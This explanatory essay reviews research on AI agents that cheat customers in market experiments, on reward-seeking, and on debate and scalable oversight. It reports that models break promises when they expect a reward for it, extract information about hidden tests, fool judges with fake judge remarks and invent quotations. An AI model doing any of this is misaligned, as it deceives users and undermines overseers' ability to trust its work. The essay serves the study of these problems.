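| AI sellers, AI customers | 0% | 100% |
| Human sellers, human customers | 66% | 78% |
| AI sellers, human customers | 44–50% | 77–78% |
| Sellers can delegate to an AI whose objective they choose, hidden from customers | 66% | 76% |
| The same, with the objective visible | 80% | 87% |

When AI systems played both sides, nobody bought anything without liability, and verifiability made no difference. The sellers charged too much, and the customers assumed, usually correctly, that the sellers would cheat. Claude planned to cheat when it was told to maximise its own earnings, and also when its instructions gave it no objective. The customers could not see the sellers' instructions, so they also avoided sellers that had been told to maximise both sides' total earnings, even though most of those sellers would have treated them honestly.

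Liability led every AI customer to enter the market, but competition did not lower prices as theory predicts. Sellers kept 12 of the 24 that each group could earn, instead of the predicted 4.

In one case, Claude was dishonest with human customers even though it earned the same from either treatment. This is a particular problem for the theory of equal markups, because Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model assumes that such a seller will be honest. Erlei had given Claude the records of 300 purchase decisions from the human market. Under verifiability, Claude then charged 4 and 8 for the two treatments, earning 2 from either. About two thirds of customers bought, as many as from human sellers. Claude gave all of them the cheap treatment, including those with major problems.

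### An objective that customers can see

Most human sellers delegated to an AI, and more did so when they could pick its objective. The most popular objectives were maximising the seller's own earnings and maximising the total earnings of seller and customer. About a fifth chose fairness.

When customers could see these choices, they moved to sellers who had taken customers' interests into account. With neither rule in place, the share of customers who picked an AI with the selfish objective fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked one that maximised total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. The groups' income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. Erlei estimates the gain from disclosure at roughly 20 percentage points, compared with 35 from liability.

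Customers could believe the objective they saw because Erlei ran each AI with that objective. When the sellers chose it, they also didn't know that customers might see their choice, so they had no reason to pick one to impress them. A real company could advertise one objective and use another. Erlei expects customers not to trust such disclosure unless regulation backs it up, since selfish sellers would claim to care too. They would have good reason to, because without either rule, sellers earned most when their AI was selfish and customers could not tell.

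An inspector could check which instructions a company gives its AI, but would also have to check whether the AI follows them. In the AI-only markets with verifiability, sellers told to care only about fairness still planned to undertreat about half of the major problems.

### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Lukas Meub repeated the AI-only experiment with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. In single rounds with neither rule, customers bought only from sellers told to maximise total earnings. Those sellers charged average prices of 2 and 6, which would only just cover their costs.

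The AI customers' choices under verifiability showed how poorly they understood the sellers' incentives. Sellers without a stated objective charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which earned them 2 and 1 respectively. Customers should have expected to get the cheap treatment every time, for an average gain of 1, less than the 1.6 they would get by not buying. Yet every customer bought. Selfish sellers charged about 5 and 9, with the same markup on both treatments, and nobody bought from them. The customers seem to have looked at the prices and ignored the markups. Avoiding the selfish sellers did them no harm, because those sellers planned to cheat anyway.

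Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most customers started buying, but the cheating continued. These are the results with neither rule, when customers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds:

| Instruction to the AI seller | Major problems undertreated | Seller's earnings per round | Customer's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objective | nearly 100% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Maximise your own earnings | 100% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
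| Care only about fairness | 2% | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Maximise total earnings | 6% | −0.8 | 6.2 |

Students in the equivalent human market undertreated 73% of major problems. By default, GPT-5.1 was less honest than the students. It was far more honest than them when instructed to consider the customer, but a business that gave it those instructions would have made no money.

Verifiability would have given a business a reason to ask its AI to be fair, even though verifiability did not make selfish sellers any more honest. With verifiability, sellers instructed to be fair earned about 0.9 per round, compared with 0.5 for selfish sellers and 0.7 for those with no objective.

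Reputation had mixed effects. When customers could recognise sellers, undertreatment by sellers with no objective fell to 87%, and their customers earned 2.9 per round instead of 1.6. Selfish sellers still undertreated every customer with a major problem, and their customers' earnings fell from 2.5 to 0.9. Reputation probably doesn't explain all of that fall. Prices were similar with and without it, and with every major problem unsolved, customers should have averaged a little over 1 in both cases. Much of the difference may come from chance variation in how many customers had minor problems.

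The customers did little to punish cheating. As long as the price was low, they kept buying from sellers they could identify. Sellers who attracted any customers served about three of the four on average.

### Paying an agent and training one

Equal markups change only what a mechanic earns, so he may go back to selling unnecessary engines if the garage returns to its old prices. Training changes the AI system itself, making rewarded behaviour more likely afterwards, even when no reward is offered.

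GPT-5.1 pursued earnings in Erlei and Meub's market because it was playing a role in a game, and training had made it good at following instructions and playing roles. It had no use for the money itself. Training therefore limits how well incentives can work on a finished AI system.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes both training and a customer's choice of whom to rehire as forms of selection. A training procedure can run many copies of a model, keep the ones whose actions earn a reward and drop the rest. A customer does something similar when she gives the next job to the copy that completed the last one. In both cases, the selection can only be as good as the judgement behind it. A customer who cannot recognise undertreatment will rehire the seller who undertreated her, and a grader who cannot recognise it will train a model to undertreat.

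Training looks like a more powerful tool than a price list, which can't give a mechanic a conscience. But a developer can reward only what a model does, not why it does it, so the model may learn to do good work or to do whatever it expects to score well.

### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes will be rewarded by its *grader*, the process that scores its work. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that follows the developer's intentions.

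The researchers separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the model's grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

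The documents had to contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preferences, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that documents attributed to European law, because it reasoned that the leadership must support the law. To check the final method, the researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

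They then tested *checkpoints*, copies that OpenAI had saved at different stages while training its o3 model, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
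|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was very honest when it believed honesty would score well. An overseer who saw only those results would have trusted it. As training went on, the model also sided more with its grader in tests of coding style, while its preferences between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

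These findings come from one older model, without the safety training that OpenAI's released models receive, and mostly from coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on an open model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Training on scored tasks evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking that this method can detect.

Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from a newer model. In Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although the prompts in those episodes had not mentioned grading and the model had not written about it. A model has to be aware of a grader to obey it, but it can be aware of one without obeying it.

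### How training spreads a trait nobody rewarded

A trait can become more common in training just because it tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action. A trait linked to quality spread even though it had no effect on the reward, and it declined when the researchers linked it to poor quality instead.

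Suppose that in 20% of its attempts at a task, a model thinks about what its grader will check. Those attempts succeed 75% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. If training copies only the successful attempts, the share that involve thinking about the grader will rise to 27% after one round and about 94% after ten.

Developers often train models on many kinds of task to stop them from learning narrow tricks. In a framework that Apollo Research published in December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues predict that this can make reward-seeking more likely, because more variety within the same total amount of training favours strategies that work everywhere.

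The example above shows why. If a developer spreads the ten rounds over ten kinds of task, a trick that helps with only one kind is rewarded in only one round and reaches 27%. Thinking about the grader helps with all ten, so it still reaches 94%. In an earlier toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise come to dominate if the training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

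Using more varied tasks still helps against the narrow tricks. It helps much less against a model that works out what each grader rewards, because that model scores well on every new task the developer adds. If graders punish its bad behaviour, it may learn only which behaviour they punish.

### Who should be liable for an AI system's advice?

Liability was the most dependable rule in Erlei's markets, but that experiment, like the one with students, enforced it automatically. In practice, a customer has to prove that the advice was bad and find someone to pay compensation.

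A model has no money, so it cannot compensate anyone. A fine would not deter it unless someone retrained it in response, and in that case it makes more sense to fine whoever can retrain it.

It makes more sense to hold the user responsible if she is a professional. A doctor who consults an AI system knows her patient, can check some of what it tells her, and is already responsible for the treatment. A business that sells an AI's advice is in a similar position, since it chooses the instructions and keeps the profits. But it makes little sense to hold a layperson responsible for missing an error that only an expert could have caught. Laypeople already bear many of these losses. Erlei mentions 2023 court cases in Britain and the United States in which people relied on information from AI systems, sometimes to their detriment.

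The developer can do the most to prevent errors that affect many users. It can test a model on thousands of cases and retrain it, while each user sees only her own cases. Making the developer liable for these errors would give it a reason to prevent them, but only if victims can prove what went wrong.

Suppose an AI medical service harms 100 people a year, at a cost of £50,000 each, and the developer could halve the number by spending £2 million a year. If every victim could prove that the service caused the harm, the improvement would save the developer £2.5 million a year in compensation, so it would pay for it. If only one in ten could, the improvement would save only £250,000, so the developer would leave the model as it was.

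Higher compensation could make up for the missing claims, but it might also make the model too cautious. If a developer pays whenever its model misses a serious illness but pays nothing when the model sends a healthy person to hospital, it has a reason to train the model to send almost everyone to hospital. This would be the overtreatment problem again, and the hospital would bear the cost.

Splitting liability seems more sensible than choosing one party. The developer could be liable for faults in the model, and the professional or business for using it on cases it was not suited to. But liability cannot do much about harms too large for any company to pay for, so someone has to look for those dangers beforehand.

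### Outside audits of AI developers

Pollution auditors in the Gujarat trial became more accurate after the plants stopped choosing and paying them. Outside auditors of AI developers need similar independence.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

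That is some evidence of METR's independence, since OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed the result. But METR could count only the cheating it detected, and readers who cannot repeat its tests have to trust its account.

Paying auditors from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would solve only part of the problem. A plant that disliked an honest report could stop paying the auditor, but an AI developer can also refuse access next time, and even an auditor that charges nothing needs access. A rule guaranteeing access would therefore matter at least as much as one about fees. If a developer has good reason to keep some of the evidence secret, a second auditor could examine it and report whether it supports the first auditor's conclusions, without publishing the evidence.

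Auditors who test the models themselves have a further difficulty, because a reward-seeking model, unlike a smoking chimney, might behave better when it is being measured. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised their tests, and one wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that. A good score from such a model is weak evidence of how it would act when it believed that nobody was grading it.

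Auditors can learn more if they see how a model changed during training. Apollo Research could compare early and late versions of o3 only because it worked with OpenAI, which had saved the checkpoints. An auditor with access only to the finished model could have repeated the promise-breaking test but not shown that the model's dependence on its grader had grown.

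## Does debate help a weaker judge find the truth?

Researchers have tested debate on real judges, both people and AI models.

In the usual experiment, a judge who cannot see a long text chooses between two answers to a question about it. Two debaters who can see the text each argue for a different answer and quote from it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it.

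They then compare her accuracy with how well she does with no help or, more commonly, with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who believed every consultant would do no better than chance.

Early results were mixed. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the text was hidden from the judge. Zhang and colleagues note that many mistakes under consultancy in that study happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges with hidden texts, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge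 answer alone.

Those models are now old, but the distinction still matters. A debater who quotes a text the judge can't see is partly acting as a search tool. Someone overseeing a capable AI system can usually see its work, such as a piece of code, but lacks the skill to judge it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, before and after hearing from AI advisers that could cite sources. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

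The consultancy results show how easily one adviser can move people in either direction:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 19% |

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer talked half of the well-informed judges out of the right one. This accounts for much of debate's apparent advantage. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy was 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but debate had raised it by only 7 points. The rest of the gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Sceptics became more accurate under both methods, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

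Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, controlled for prior beliefs more carefully. The researchers wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a narrower question to which that belief was relevant, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. They answered it again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

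The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs in each condition, so they could count both the people whom debate corrected and those it misled. Of the 507 participants, only 92 were in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Under consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy barely changed. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

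This is encouraging, but the effect is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The two groups finished only 9 points apart, which could easily happen by chance with so few people. The case for debate rests on how much the debate group improved, but that group started lower and had more room to do so. Among people who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose sharply, from 20% to 44%, but was still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

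An overseer could get more accurate verdicts from the same debates by combining several people's judgements. When Carro and colleagues grouped people in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it made them more confident but no more accurate.

### AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models. This is how often some of them were right, before and after:

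| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the facts, so a persuasive falsehood could hurt their judgment more than a persuasive truth could help it.

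To make the comparison with people fairer, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4's judgments moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. The paper's title is too sweeping, since debate did help some AI judges. But a model told to hold a belief may just be following instructions, so these results are weak evidence about whether debate can correct a model's real mistakes.

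Panels of seven judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion helped only panels made up of different models, as one would expect if copies of the same model share their errors.

### A single critic

In the experiments so far, the researchers assigned somebody to defend a false answer. Elasky and colleagues dropped this rule to test whether debate could supply labels for training. One model solves a problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge who can see the problem decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with a setup in which the solver defends its own answer without a critic. That setup is a fairer test than ordinary consultancy, because a judge who always believed the solver would be right as often as the solver was.

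Researchers tested five pairs of models on either 976 programming problems or 120 abstract puzzles. They scored the judges by giving equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and did not raise it for the other two. One of the three gains halved when the judge had simpler instructions.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In training, accepting fewer wrong answers matters more than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

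In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and having a critic led the judge to check less for itself. When one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which did more harm.

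Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Cutting the later rounds made no measurable difference, which suggests that a developer who wants to label a finished answer can use a single critique instead of a full debate.

### What happens when the debaters learn

Training a model is a harder test of debate, because the model can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

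When the judge worked without a critic, the solver learned to fool it. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. The judge's replies also became less careful and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then trained the same model to play the critic as well, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the right answers themselves reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap:

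(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without correct answers to check against cannot tell when a model starts getting worse, and so does not know when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critic then helped. It made no difference with the stronger judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' result. The two studies differ about the critic. Elasky and colleagues used ordinary, untrained models as critics, but in early trials by Kenton and colleagues an untrained critic was no better than no critic. An untrained critic may be good enough for judging a fixed model's answers, while a solver that keeps learning needs a critic that learns too.

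Facing the weakened judge, the trained critics invented quotations from the solver and put their claims in capitals. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to at most 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. They now think that debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

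### Advisers who cooperate

If debaters learn to persuade, asking them to agree might be better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI advisers look for the *crux* of their disagreement, meaning the premise or step it depends on. After each exchange, an adviser could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge read the whole discussion and then decided.

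They used 620 graduate-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at first. The judges were two small models:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never interact | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |
| The better adviser alone | 64.6% |

Judges did much better with debate than with no help, but they would have done just as well by picking one of the two advisers at random. They evidently learned what the possible answers were, but very little about which was right.

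Cooperation did better mainly because the advisers, rather than the judge, effectively decided the answer. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini, the only judge with a reported figure, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. When GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, it changed its answer in 86% of its moves, so the two often agreed because GPT-4o had given way. That pair averaged 56.5% accuracy when cooperating, below the 59.3% the judges reached after reading the two advisers' separate arguments.

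The benefit also depended on the judge. With that same pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better on average with cooperation than with debate, while the stronger ones did about 3 points worse. A judge who can follow an argument learns from hearing the two sides attack each other's claims, and misses that information if the advisers settle their differences first.

The method also assumes that both advisers are honest. Jiang and colleagues think a dishonest model would harm debate just as badly, but a debater gains by exposing its opponent. Cooperation looks useful when advisers make honest mistakes but risky when they may deceive. It cannot help when both advisers start with the same wrong answer, and the experiment excluded such questions.

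### When the gap grows

None of these studies says how much worse oversight gets as the overseen system pulls further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's rating at some task is G and the other system's is H, the overseer's chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

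The researchers had many models play four games against one another: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding and finding sabotage in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They worked out how each model's rating in a game rose with its general ability. An overseer with the same rating as her opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance.

They projected that oversight of a system 400 points ahead in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. Debate's higher figure mostly reflects chance, since a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, but guessing almost never wins the other games. Under this projection, a judge overseeing such a system would learn almost nothing from debate.

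The trend in debate was more hopeful. Better judges were more accurate, but better debaters did not win the judge over more often, presumably because their opponents had improved too. In the code game, however, stronger models improved more as saboteurs than as inspectors.

One response to a large gap in ability is to oversee in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Suppose that an overseer as capable as the system she oversees succeeds 91% of the time, and that each 100 points of general ability add 100 points to either side's rating. She then has a 50% chance against a system 400 points ahead. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four stages of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time, because there are more stages that can fail.

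These are projections from fitted lines, and they assume that the stages are independent. But a model that learned a bad habit at one stage could pass it on to the next.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because what the judge can learn from the debate differs between them. Debate helps most reliably when the judge lacks a fact that a debater can show her. It helps less when she can already see all the relevant information, and only if a debater spots mistakes she would miss.

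This also explains why a larger gap between judge and debater can help or hurt. Debaters can teach a judge who knows less than they do, but a judge who reasons less well will find their arguments harder to check. Carro and colleagues' participants knew little about nuclear fusion, yet could notice when one side had no reply. Gemma-3-4B answered more questions correctly at the start than they did, but was much worse at rejecting bad arguments. The difference between people and AI judges may therefore depend more on the particular models and questions than on anything general about people.

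The choice of comparison can also make debate look better than it would be in use. Suppose an AI adviser is right about 90 of 100 questions. A user who always believes it will be right 90 times. If every answer faces an opponent arguing for the best alternative, a judge who picks the right side in 70% of debates will be right only 70 times. She would do better to believe the adviser every time, unless she can tell which ten answers are doubtful. Experiments that assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time cannot show this, because their adviser is no longer usually right.

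Kenton and colleagues' experiment comes closest to how a developer would use debate on hard-to-check work. The judge could see the problem and lacked only skill, the models chose their own answers, and they trained long enough to find the judge's weaknesses. The main limitation is that the experiment used mathematical problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. The judge only had to decide which, so a solver could succeed with poor reasoning.

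A better test would keep that design but use a task that calls for judgement, such as deciding whether a research paper's evidence supports its conclusion. Specialists could settle the answers in advance and hide them from everyone involved in the training. Some of the papers should contain errors that the debaters tend to miss, since neither debater will point out an error that both have overlooked. The researchers should compare debate with a judge working alone, a judge hearing from one adviser that chooses its own answer, and a judge reading a single critique, and should repeat the test with progressively weaker judges. They should also include some human judges, because a method that works only when one AI model judges another would still require people to trust the AI judge.
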